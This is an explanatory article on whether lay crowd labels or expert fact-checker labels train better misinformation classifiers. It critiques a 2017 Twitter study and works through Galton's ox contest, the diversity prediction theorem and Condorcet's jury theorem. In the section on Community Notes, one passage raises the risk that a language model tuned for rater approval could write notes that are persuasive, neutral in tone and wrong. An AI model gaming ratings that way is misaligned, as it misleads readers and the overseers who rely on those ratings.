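# Crowd labels and expert labels for training misinformation classifiers: when non-experts judge accuracy better

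## What a misinformation classifier learns from, and who supplies the labels

A misinformation classifier is a computer program that estimates whether a piece of online content, such as a post, a news article or a thread of replies, is accurate. Social media companies and researchers build these programs because far more content appears each day than people could check by hand. A typical classifier learns from examples that people have already judged. Those people may be many non-experts or a few professionals, usually journalists or fact-checkers. A line of theory going back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 holds that many mediocre judges can, under certain conditions, outdo one good judge. Some results on misinformation seem to point the same way, contrary to common sense, but it is unclear whether the theory explains them.

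### From labelled examples to predictions

Each training example pairs an item with a training label, which is the answer somebody attached to it ("true", "false", or a number on a scale). The developer turns the item into features, which are measurable properties such as the share of replies that contain a question mark, the age of the author's account, or a numerical summary of the wording. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as few errors as possible. The developer tests that rule on items the algorithm did not use in its search.

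The algorithm is trained only to match the labels. If the people who labelled the examples tended to mark badly punctuated posts as false, whatever the posts claimed, a rule that penalises bad punctuation would fit those examples well but would later misjudge true posts by careless writers.

For many tasks, it hardly matters who supplies the labels, because good labels are easy to get. Anyone can label a photograph of a cat in about a second because everything they need is in the picture, and five people will nearly always give the same answer. But a post reporting that a hospital has closed its maternity ward doesn't contain enough information to show whether the ward has closed, so somebody has to check.

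Two categories, true and false, are often too few for labeling articles. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that a typical article makes several claims, some more prominent and some more accurate than others. An article can even mislead without claiming anything, by asking a question that invites the wrong inference. Meta's *How fact-checking works* lists six ratings: False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire and True. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) splits truthfulness into seven dimensions for raters to judge separately.

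A classifier is most useful while a story is still spreading, when there is the least evidence to judge it by. Researchers who want labels for new articles can't rely on published fact-checks, because fact-checkers may never review those articles. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, the researchers hired six professional fact-checkers to rate each new article around the time ordinary respondents saw it, and used the fact-checkers' most common answer as the verdict.

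### Lay raters and experts

A lay rater is a person without professional training in verification who judges whether a claim, post or article is accurate. Some lay raters work for a small fee through marketplaces for short online tasks, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and others are volunteers on a social media platform. A single lay judgement is weak evidence, so the developer collects several for each item and combines them into a crowd label by averaging the scores or taking the majority answer.

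An expert label comes from one professional or a small panel, mostly journalists and fact-checkers, though a study or platform may use librarians, scientists or doctors instead. To check one item, a fact-checker may call sources, consult public data and authenticate images. Soprano describes professionals who revise their assessments together until they agree. This work is slow, and few people can do it.

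Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, collected crowd and expert labels for the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged as worth checking. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Mechanical Turk and showed each of them the headlines and opening sentences of 20 articles. Participants rated each article on seven scales related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in detail.

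In that design, the two groups differ both in who they are and in what they looked at. This is common in the field, and it means that a gap between crowd labels and expert labels could come entirely from how much research each group did, rather than from expertise.

Companies have also mixed the two sources. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, a post from 2019, describes outside evaluators who gave up to nine opinions on a video, with medical doctors advising on videos about specific treatments. YouTube used the evaluators' consensus to build models that reviewed hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, including many videos that no evaluator had watched.

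### Two ways of keeping score

Studies in this area report their results mainly in two measures. AUC (short for "area under the curve") applies when a model gives each item a score and the answer key has two categories. It is the probability that the model scores a random true item above a random false one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{true}} > s_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{false}})$$

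Suppose a model gives three true articles scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false articles scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true article scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one true and one false article (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 is stranger than a value near it, because the model then tends to rank false articles above true ones, and reversing its scores would improve it.

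Correlation applies when both sides give graded ratings. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two ratings of article $i$, and the barred letters are the averages. If a journalist rates four articles 1, 3, 5 and 7 for accuracy, and a crowd's average ratings are 3, 2, 5 and 4, the correlation is 0.6. If the crowd had given 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would be 1, even though the crowd never used the ends of the scale and matched the journalist's number only once. So a crowd's ratings can correlate very well with journalists' ratings while being far too generous to false articles. That is harmless for ranking articles by risk, but a platform that wants to label everything below a fixed score has to correct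 for it.

### What "better than experts" could mean

Both measures need an answer key, which in most misinformation studies consists of expert labels. Experts do not always agree. The ratings of the three fact-checkers in the study by Allen and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.62, barely higher than that between the journalist and the crowd in the example above. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared *The Washington Post* with PolitiFact and found near-complete agreement on whether statements were false or misleading, but only moderate agreement on how deceptive they were. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues borrow the phrase "alloyed gold standard" to describe journalists' ratings as the best available indicator, but an imperfect one. They have decent reasons for still using these ratings, including fact-checkers' codified procedures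 and journalists' strong professional ethos of keeping their opinions out of their judgements.

If accuracy is measured by agreement with experts, though, it is not obvious how anyone could judge it better than they do. The claim that crowds do better combines three questions, and evidence on one is often weak evidence on the others.

Testing whether a crowd is closer to the truth than an expert requires an answer key that comes from neither group. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, note that radiology has such keys because a biopsy eventually confirms or rules out the tumour, and that forecasting has them because the event either happens or doesn't. Misinformation researchers rarely have anything as good, so they use expert labels, and the expert's mistakes then count as correct answers.

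The same paper contains an example of how badly this can go, explained here using 100 articles for illustration. Suppose the expert labels are wrong on ten of them. A classifier that gets all 100 right will agree with the experts on 90. A classifier that repeats all ten of the experts' mistakes and makes ten more elsewhere will also agree with them on 90, but its true accuracy is only 80%. The same problem applies to crowds. Without some assumption about whether the crowd's errors coincide with the experts' errors, an agreement score can't show which group is more accurate.

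Whether an article is misleading may be a matter of degree rather than a question with a single correct answer. If so, an article that 90% of people find misleading is more misleading than one that 60% do, and disagreement between raters is information rather than error. This approach is reasonable for judging tone or harm, but much less reasonable for factual questions such as whether a maternity ward is open.

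Researchers can test how well a crowd predicts an expert's ratings without knowing whether the articles are accurate. In their experiment with crowd workers, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues had four journalists rate every article. They held out one journalist's ratings and measured how well the ratings from panels of lay raters and from panels of the remaining journalists each correlated with the held-out ratings. They justify this method by arguing that a platform that would trust one journalist's judgement should also trust a crowd that predicts a second journalist better than the first one does.

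The comparison is fair in that both panels try to match the same journalist's judgments. If anything, it favours the panel of journalists, because their common training may lead them to make the same mistakes as their colleague. A crowd that still matches those judgments better has shown something useful, but it is not necessarily closer to the truth, because it may have picked up the same mistakes.

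Whether a classifier performs better when trained on the crowd's labels depends on the quality of each label, how many items the labels cover, whether the errors are random or follow some feature of the items, and whether the training examples resemble the content the classifier will later be used on. Ten thousand rough labels might well train a better classifier than three hundred careful ones. A crowd could also be right more often than the experts and still train a worse classifier, if its remaining errors are all biased in the same direction.

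In *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads*, Buntain and Golbeck (2017) trained one classifier on crowd labels and another on journalists' labels, then tested both on Twitter threads about 35 political stories that journalists at BuzzFeed News had fact-checked. The classifier trained on crowd labels had an AUC of 0.74, while the one trained on journalists' labels had an AUC of 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

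The experiment compares trained classifiers, scored against other journalists' labels. Condorcet's theory is about whether a group's verdict is true, so reading this result as an example of the wisdom of crowds requires several further assumptions.

### Where human labels enter today

Platforms now combine classifiers, language models and people, and people make judgements at more points than in 2017. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, describe a similar sequence on X, Meta's platforms and TikTok. A classifier first screens new posts for severe harm, such as calls for violence. Posts that are merely misleading mostly stay up, and volunteers can propose notes that add context.

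Outside the United States, Meta still works with professional fact-checkers. Its software flags likely misinformation using signals such as users' reports and comments expressing disbelief. Fact-checkers research and rate the post, and the software then attaches a notice to identical or nearly identical copies. Users therefore help select the posts that experts label. In the United States, Meta has replaced the fact-checkers with notes written by volunteers. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports a test in 16 Latin American countries that could lead to the same change there.

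Language models now write many of the notes on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own automated writer, which produced 52% of the notes that X showed broadly in June 2026. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear by rating them, and their ratings serve as training labels throughout the system. One classifier learns from past outcomes which posts are likely to get a note that raters find helpful. Another predicts how raters will respond to a draft. The developers also gave a version of the language model Grok extra training on Community Notes data.

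Ratings can also provide a reward for training a model to write notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training one model to predict how users with different viewpoints would rate a note, then adjusting the note-writing model to raise the predicted score. Ratings can be used to evaluate notes too. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used 108,169 ratings from volunteers on X to compare notes by their own language model with notes by people. According to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, the company also uses outside evaluators' feedback to evaluate and train its systems.

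Professional fact-checkers also use language models. Those interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) use AI to gather evidence and find claims that somebody has already checked, though many want a person to approve anything before publication.

The volunteers on X rate whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is accurate. Li, De and colleagues recognize that this poses a danger for their own proposal, because a language model tuned to win high ratings could become very good at writing notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and wrong.

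## The Twitter study in which crowd labels beat journalists' labels

In 2017, Buntain and Golbeck set out to build a program that could recognise false political stories on Twitter, but they had very few such stories to train it on. Two existing datasets contained accuracy judgements about other Twitter content, one from lay raters and the other from journalists. Buntain and Golbeck trained one classifier on each dataset and a third on both, then applied all three to the political stories. Neither dataset was built to compare lay raters with journalists, and the two differ in many ways besides who supplied the labels.

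### CREDBANK: thirty lay ratings for each event

The lay ratings come from CREDBANK (Mitra and Gilbert, 2015), a dataset covering 96 days of Twitter in late 2014 and early 2015. Mitra and Gilbert collected more than a billion tweets and used software to find groups of words that tended to occur together, which gave 46,850 candidate topics. For each topic, ten Mechanical Turk workers decided whether it concerned a real event, and only 1,049 topics passed. Thirty workers then rated the accuracy of each event on a scale from −2 ("Certainly Inaccurate") to +2 ("Certainly Accurate"), within a few hours of its appearance on Twitter.

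These raters worked from three search terms rather than a specific claim. The terms "kobe, dwight, something", for example, referred to an argument between two basketball players during a game. Raters opened the search, read the latest tweets, chose a rating and typed a reason for it. Some who could find no common theme in the tweets chose "Certainly Inaccurate", so a rating of −2 sometimes meant only that the search terms were poor.

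Mitra and Gilbert chose 30 raters after a pilot with 50 events. They collected 40 lay ratings of each event, along with ratings from three reference librarians at their university. For every panel size from 1 to 40, they drew 10,000 random panels of lay raters and measured how closely each panel's average ratings correlated with the librarians' averages. The correlation rose with panel size and levelled off at about 30.

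The librarians used much the same screen as the lay raters, so both groups had similar information, which is unusual in this field. But the pilot is still limited evidence. The correlations in Mitra and Gilbert's chart lie roughly between 0.3 and 0.6, so even large panels agreed only moderately with the librarians. The correlations levelled off as panels grew, which shows that a 31st rater would have added little, but this would have happened even if the lay raters and the librarians had disagreed systematically. Like the lay raters, the librarians read tweets on a search page without verifying anything.

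Mitra and Gilbert also report an intraclass correlation of 0.77 for the average of the thirty ratings, which means that about 77% of the variation in the averages comes from real differences between events and the rest from differences between raters. The standard formula then gives a correlation of only about 0.10 for a single rater. Averaging therefore turned very noisy individual ratings into fairly repeatable scores, though those scores could still be wrong.

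For about 95% of the events, more than half of the raters chose "Certainly Accurate" (+2). Labelling events by majority answer would have marked almost all of them as true, leaving a classifier few false examples to learn from. Buntain and Golbeck used the average rating instead, because it can separate events that have the same majority answer. If 26 raters give an event +2 and four give it +1, its average is 1.87. If 17 give +2, seven give +1 and six give 0, the average is 1.37. The researchers labelled the 15% of events with the highest averages as true and the 15% with the lowest as false, and dropped the rest.

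This changed what the label "false" meant. Only 49 of the dataset's 1,049 events lacked a majority for "Certainly Accurate", but 15% of the dataset is about 157 events. If the selection drew on all the events, at least 108 of the roughly 157 "false" examples were events that most lay raters had called certainly accurate. The classifier was learning to distinguish events that nearly everyone felt sure about from events that some people had doubts about.

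### PHEME: journalists judging with hindsight

The journalists' labels come from PHEME, a dataset that *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail. It contains 330 Twitter threads, each made up of a widely shared tweet that passed on a rumour, plus the replies to it. Most concern five breaking news stories, including the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting in Paris and the Germanwings plane crash. The others follow individual rumours, such as one that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto.

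Journalists at the Swiss news service swissinfo.ch followed these events as they happened but labelled the rumours only afterwards, once people agreed on the facts. They judged 159 threads true and 68 false, and marked the other 103 as unverified. That leaves at most 227 threads for training a classifier to separate true from false. There are even fewer separate verdicts, because the journalists judged whole stories, and the 330 threads belong to only 140 stories.

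Lay raters also contributed to PHEME. The researchers paid 233 crowd workers to mark, among other things, whether each reply agreed with the rumour, disagreed with it, asked for more information or just commented. The share of tweets expressing disagreement later became one of the inputs to the "journalists'" classifier, which therefore predicted journalists' labels partly from lay raters' judgments.

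Zubiaga and colleagues found that this evidence was weak while a rumour was unresolved. Twitter users tended to support unverified rumours whether or not they later proved true. Users readily denied false rumours only after somebody had debunked them. Debunking typically took over 14 hours, while confirming a true rumour took about two. A classifier trained on complete threads can therefore learn to recognise how people react to a debunking, which is of little use for a false story that nobody in the thread has debunked.

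### The test: 35 threads about politics

The test stories originally came from Facebook. In September 2016, BuzzFeed News reporters rated all 2,282 posts that nine political pages published over seven weekdays. Three of the pages belonged to mainstream outlets, three to hyperpartisan outlets on the left and three to their counterparts on the right. The reporters rated each post as mostly true, mostly false, a mixture of the two, or without factual content. Reporters who were unsure could ask for a second rating, and one person settled any differences and reviewed every post rated mostly false.

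Buntain and Golbeck searched Twitter for the headlines of these posts and took up to three popular tweets for each headline. This gave them 35 threads, 15 about stories rated mostly true and 20 about stories rated mostly false.

The answer key is decent but imperfect. The owner of one right-wing page disputed its ratings after publication, and BuzzFeed News changed four of them from "mostly false", one of them to "mostly true". It rejected most of his other objections. Such mistakes matter in a test this small. With 15 true threads and 20 false ones, there are 300 true-false pairs, and each true thread appears in 20 of them. Moving a single true thread from the bottom of the ranking to the top would therefore raise the AUC by almost 0.07.

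A larger worry is that all 104 posts the reporters rated as mostly false came from the hyperpartisan pages. A classifier that could recognise only the kind of tweet and audience that such pages attract might therefore score well above chance without any information about whether a given story is true. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) warns about this problem in another dataset, whose labelling method can lead models to learn the characteristics of each publisher instead of those of fake news.

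### How the classifiers worked

Buntain and Golbeck described each thread with 45 features of four kinds. Structural features included the number of tweets and the depth of reply chains. User features included account age and number of followers. Text features included question marks, pronouns and emotional tone. The rest tracked how some of these quantities changed over the life of the thread. None of the features compared a claim with information from outside Twitter.

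With 45 features and only a few hundred training examples, some features will match the labels by chance. Buntain and Golbeck therefore pruned the features separately for each dataset, keeping the set that best predicted its labels. For PHEME they kept seven features, including the measure of disagreement.

They then trained random forests. A decision tree sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than a fifth of the tweets contain a picture. A single tree easily fits accidental patterns, so a random forest combines the predictions of many trees. Each tree uses a random sample of the examples and a random subset of the features at each question. The proportion of trees that predict "true" can serve as the thread's score.

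The table shows how the three classifiers performed on the 35 political threads. The standard errors in the last column are estimates, explained in the next part.

| Source of training labels | AUC | Accuracy | p-value | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters (CREDBANK) | 0.738 | 65.29% | 0.094 | 0.088 |
| Journalists (PHEME) | 0.365 | 34.14% | 0.153 | 0.094 |
| Both together | 0.531 | 51.00% | 0.591 | 0.100 |

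The classifier trained on crowd labels clearly has the best figures. Its accuracy looks less impressive next to a trivial rule, though. Since 20 of the 35 threads are false, a program that always answered "false" would be right 57% of the time. An accuracy of 65.29% amounts to about 23 correct answers, three more than that program would get. (No single run on 35 threads can produce exactly 65.29%, so the figures must be averages over several runs.)

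A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. At the usual threshold of 0.05, none of the three classifiers differs significantly from guessing.

### How much of the gap could be luck

The PHEME classifier, trained on journalists' labels, did worse than chance. Reversing its scores would have raised its AUC to about 0.63, but nobody could have known to do that without the test answers. Of the 0.37 gap in AUC between the two classifiers, about 0.24 comes from the CREDBANK classifier doing better than chance and about 0.13 from the PHEME classifier doing worse.

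The ranking may have been backwards because patterns from breaking news had the opposite meaning in political news. For example, many objections in the replies might suggest that a rumour during a siege is false, but under a political story they might only show that it has reached the other party's supporters. This is a guess, but it fits the poor result for the pooled data. If a feature suggests "true" in one dataset and "false" in the other, combining the datasets will make it harder for the classifier to learn from that feature.

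The backwards ranking could also be an accident of a small test. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, provide a formula for how much an AUC would vary between test samples of the same size:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_t-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_f-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_t \, n_f}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUC, and $n_t$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of true and false threads. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random true threads both score above one random false thread, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random true thread scores above two random false ones. Without the individual scores, one can approximate these probabilities as $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

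For the CREDBANK classifier, $A = 0.738$ gives $Q_1 \approx 0.585$ and $Q_2 \approx 0.627$. With 15 true threads and 20 false ones, the standard error is about 0.088, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.91. The corresponding range for the PHEME classifier runs from about 0.18 to 0.55. This includes 0.5, so the classifier may not really tend to rank stories backwards.

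Buntain and Golbeck do not report a test of the difference between the two classifiers, which is what the claim about crowds and journalists depends on. If the two AUCs were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.088^2 + 0.094^2} \approx 0.13$$

and the observed difference would be 2.9 times as large as that, which is hard to put down to luck. The two classifiers scored the same threads, however, so their AUCs are probably correlated. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to correct for this. A positive correlation would make the standard error smaller and the case for a real difference stronger. With the most unfavourable correlation possible, the standard error would be about 0.18, and the difference would still be slightly more than twice as large.

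These calculations treat the 35 threads as separate cases, but up to three threads share a headline, and those threads share a verdict and probably resemble each other in other ways. The 15 true threads could come from as few as five headlines and the 20 false ones from as few as seven. If they did, and threads that share a headline added no new information, the test would have only 12 separate cases. The standard error of the difference would then be about 0.23, and the difference would be only 1.6 times its standard error. The effective number of cases is presumably between 12 and 35. The formula also leaves out variation from training, since a different sample of events or rumours would have produced different classifiers.

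So the classifier trained on crowd labels probably did better on this kind of story, but this is far from certain. The evidence that the crowd labels contained more information is much weaker. For that question, the direction of the PHEME classifier's ranking matters less than how far it is from chance. Reversing that ranking gives an AUC of 0.635, and the crowd-trained classifier's 0.738 is only 0.10 higher, which is less than one standard error.

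### What differed besides the raters

Even a large and certain gap would not show that lay raters judged accuracy better than journalists, because the two groups never judged the same items. Nobody checked the CREDBANK ratings against what actually happened either, so it is unknown how often the lay raters were right.

The most important difference is probably what each classifier had to learn to tell apart. CREDBANK covered any event people were tweeting about, including football matches, music awards and the Ebola outbreak, and the study kept only the events with the highest and lowest ratings. The CREDBANK classifier therefore learned to separate well-attested events from doubtful ones. PHEME contained only rumours, so the PHEME classifier had the harder task of separating doubtful stories that proved true from those that proved false. The political test mixed ordinary news with misleading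 partisan stories, so it looks more like the CREDBANK task.

The datasets also started out in different forms. A CREDBANK event was a collection of tweets matching a search, and a PHEME thread was a popular tweet with its replies. Buntain and Golbeck adapted the CREDBANK events and the political tweets to PHEME's form so that they could calculate the same features for all three datasets. If anything, that should have favored the PHEME classifier. But disagreement, a feature the classifier relied on, carried over badly. People had marked it by hand in PHEME, while a program had to infer it in the test threads, which probably made it noisier.

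The balance of the labels also differed. Half of the examples from CREDBANK were true, compared with 70% of the resolved PHEME threads. A classifier trained mostly on true examples tends to answer "true", which lowers its accuracy on a test where most threads are false. This can't explain the PHEME classifier's low AUC, however, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the threads.

The journalists should have had an advantage because they knew how each story had ended when they judged it. The test labels should also have favoured them, because other journalists wrote those labels and may share their habits of judgement. The best point in favour of the crowd labels is that the CREDBANK classifier did well on test labels that lay raters had no part in writing.

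### Believability and accuracy

Buntain and Golbeck's explanation is that the CREDBANK raters judged how believable an event seemed, using signals inside Twitter. The 45 features measure similar signals, so a classifier could learn to imitate the raters. Journalists draw on evidence from outside Twitter, which the features do not capture. A journalist's label may therefore be more accurate but harder to learn from, and Buntain and Golbeck do not argue that the lay raters knew more.

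The reasons CREDBANK raters gave for their ratings support this account. Some wrote that news sources had confirmed the event, and others wrote that lots of people were tweeting about it. These raters were relying on the source and volume of the tweets, both of which a program can measure.

The explanation also requires that the more believable stories in these 35 threads tended to be the accurate ones, because the test was about which stories were true, not which looked believable. That is plausible for hyperpartisan stories from 2016, many of which had lurid headlines and came from little-known websites. It would be much less plausible for a false story written in the style of a news agency, which a classifier that had learned believability would probably miss.

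The raters also may not have judged independently. In the earlier stage, when workers decided whether a topic was an event, Mitra and Gilbert doubled the pay of those whose answers matched the most common one. They say they designed the accuracy task on the same principles but don't specify whether it included the bonus. If it did, raters had a reason to guess what others would answer. Even without a bonus, thirty people who read the same stream of tweets can all fall for the same convincing rumour.

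Buntain and Golbeck acknowledge that differences between the datasets could account for their result. To address this, they propose having crowd workers and journalists judge the same threads. Researchers could then train two classifiers that differed only in their labels and see directly where the two groups disagreed.

They published all three datasets in a common format, which would make the original comparison easy to repeat, but nobody seems to have published a replication. Other researchers have mostly used the underlying data for other purposes. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* calls CREDBANK and PHEME "not ideal for fake news detection" and notes that researchers use them more often to detect rumours.

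## What averaging and majority voting predict

Two old mathematical results explain why combining judgements can help. One is about averaging many numerical ratings, and the other is about majority votes between two answers. Both give exact conditions for a crowd to beat an expert, and CREDBANK's ratings do not meet one of those conditions.

### Galton's ox

*Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907), still the standard example of a wise crowd, analysed a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after being slaughtered and dressed. Galton discarded 13 of the roughly 800 cards as defective or illegible. The median, or middle, of the other 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the dressed ox weighed 1,198, an error of less than 1%.

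Those figures are slightly off. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's worksheets and found a median of 1,208 pounds and a true weight of 1,197. Galton's draft had the right median and the right error (11 pounds) but a miscopied weight for the ox, so the difference between the median and the weight didn't match the error. In the printed version, the median was changed instead of the weight.

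Retellings also differ in which figure they use as the crowd's estimate. Popular accounts tend to use the mean, as James Surowiecki did in his 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds*. Galton used the median, because a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He gave the mean only after a reader named Hooker wrote in to ask about it. The mean was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight according to Wallis's figures.

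Galton's ox-weighing contest is poor evidence about lay raters. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most entrants in such competitions were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. Galton (1907) replied that the wildest guesses were too far off to have come from such people, but admitted that he had no facts to test this. It is also a single contest, and a median can easily look good against individual guesses. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that if the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median. The median therefore automatically beats about half the crowd.

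### Why averages work

Suppose several lay raters score one article for accuracy, and the correct score is $\theta$. Each rating $x_i$ is the correct score plus two kinds of error:

$$x_i = \theta + b + e_i$$

Here $b$ is the group offset, the error that all the raters share on this article. The other term, $e_i$, is rater noise, which is peculiar to each rater. It averages zero over many raters and has variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise is independent from one rater to the next, the mean of $n$ ratings has an expected squared error of

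$$E[(\bar{x}-\theta)^2] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term does not shrink because averaging $n$ copies of the same offset gives the same offset. The second term shrinks because the variances of $n$ independent errors add up to $n\sigma^2$, and dividing the total error by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The cross term is zero because the noise has mean zero.

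If lay raters on a seven-point scale share an offset of 0.5 and have noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, a single rater has an expected squared error of 2.5. Averaging ten raters reduces this to 0.475 and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 0.27, but adding more raters can never reduce it below 0.25.

Now compare them with a fact-checker whose expected squared error is $\tau^2$. The crowd does better when

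$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2 - b^2}$$

provided that $b^2$ is smaller than $\tau^2$. If the fact-checker is typically off by 0.7, so that $\tau^2 = 0.49$, ten lay raters are enough. If the lay raters' offset were 0.7 or more, no crowd would be large enough. The same is true if the platform can afford three fact-checkers whose errors are all independent noise. Their average has an expected squared error of about 0.16, well below the lay raters' floor of 0.25.

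After the first few dozen raters, the size of their shared offset matters much more than how many there are. At the Plymouth show, the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. With 787 guesses, noise alone would give the mean a typical error of 2.2 pounds. The mean was within a pound of the true weight, which suggests that the visitors had almost no shared offset. That is quite plausible for people who handled cattle and had no reason to favour a heavy ox. A shared offset is more likely when people rate political news.

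### The diversity prediction theorem

A second formula often appears in arguments for crowds. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, argues that diverse groups predict better, and calls it a mathematical fact that diversity matters as much as accurate individual models. The fact in question is the diversity prediction theorem. If $c$ is the mean of the ratings $x_i$, then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-c)^2$$

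The squared error of the crowd's mean rating equals the average squared error of the individual ratings minus their average squared distance from that mean. If the correct score is 3 and three raters answer 2, 4 and 6, their mean is 4 and the crowd's squared error is 1. The average individual squared error is 11/3 and the average squared distance from the mean is 8/3, which gives the same difference of 1.

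This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of numbers. As *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes, it does not require the ratings to be independent. Because the spread can't be negative, the crowd's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members. This guarantee is weak, because the crowd can still be less accurate than most of its members. For example, if nine raters correctly answer 3 and a tenth answers 7, the mean is 3.4.

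The theorem also doesn't show that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate. If the three raters answer 2, 6 and 7 instead, the spread rises from 2.67 to 4.67, but the crowd's squared error rises from 1 to 4, because the average individual error has risen more than the spread. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects to Page that greater diversity doesn't guarantee a more accurate crowd unless individual accuracy holds steady. The objection seems right, because although the two terms on the right-hand side have equal weight, nobody can change one and be sure that the other will stay the same.

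The formula with the offset is more useful than the diversity theorem for choosing between crowd and expert labels, because it separates the error that a larger crowd removes from the error that it doesn't. The diversity theorem only describes an existing set of ratings, and a developer can't use it to calculate the crowd's error without knowing the correct score. Page also gives a version of the offset formula with an extra term for correlated errors, which the next section discusses.

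### Condorcet's jury theorem

Many labels are simply "true" or "false", and for these the relevant result is Condorcet's. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list its assumptions. There are two answers, one of them correct, and before anybody votes they are equally likely. Every rater has the same competence $p$, the probability of judging an item correctly. The votes are independent, meaning that, given the truth about an item, one rater's error says nothing about another's. The majority answer wins. With an odd number of raters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is then

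$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $h$ raters are right, and the sum covers every value of $h$ that makes a majority. If $p$ is strictly between one half and 1, $P_n$ rises with every pair of raters added and approaches 1.

This is because two raters added to an existing panel can change its verdict only if the panel split by a single vote. In that case all the earlier votes but one cancel out, so the verdict matches the vote of one rater, who is right with probability $p$. The new pair corrects a wrong verdict if both are right, with probability $(1-p)p^2$, and overturns a right verdict if both are wrong, with probability $p(1-p)^2$. With $p = 0.6$ these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the extra pair helps more often than it hurts.

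The table gives the probability of a correct majority for three levels of competence.

| Number of votes | Each rater right 40% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% | 99.6% |
| 17 | 20% | 80% | 99.7% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 39 | 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Lay raters who are right 60% of the time need 17 votes to match one fact-checker who is right 80% of the time. That could well be worthwhile if the lay raters take a minute each and the fact-checker takes a day. But fact-checkers can vote too, and the majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time, which takes 39 lay raters to match. Comparing a large crowd with a single expert therefore favors the crowd, because only the crowd benefits from voting.

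Grofman and his co-authors also give an approximate exchange rate between numbers and competence, which suits large panels. In a slightly rearranged form, the number of lay raters with competence $q$ needed to replace each expert with competence $p$ is

$$\frac{(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2 \,/\, p(1-p)}{(q-\tfrac{1}{2})^2 \,/\, q(1-q)}$$

If an expert is right 80% of the time and lay raters are right 60% of the time, it takes 13.5 lay raters to replace the expert. If the lay raters are right only 55% of the time, it takes about 56. Nobody knows how accurate a group of lay raters is to within five percentage points without testing them, so any claim about how many it takes to replace an expert is shaky.

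The column for 40% shows that, by the same theorem, when raters are right less than half the time, each extra pair makes the majority vote less accurate, so the best panel is a single rater. This can happen with misinformation, because people who invent stories often try to make them convincing. If a hoax fools 60% of lay raters, the majority in a crowd of 25 will call it true 85% of the time, and the lopsided vote will seem to confirm the hoax.

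### Weighting unequal raters

A simple majority counts all votes equally, which wastes information if some raters are better than others. The majority can even be wrong more than half the time when the raters are, on average, right more than half the time. Grofman and colleagues give the example of one perfect judge and two who are right 28% of the time. The three judges are right 52% of the time on average, but their majority is right only 48% of the time.

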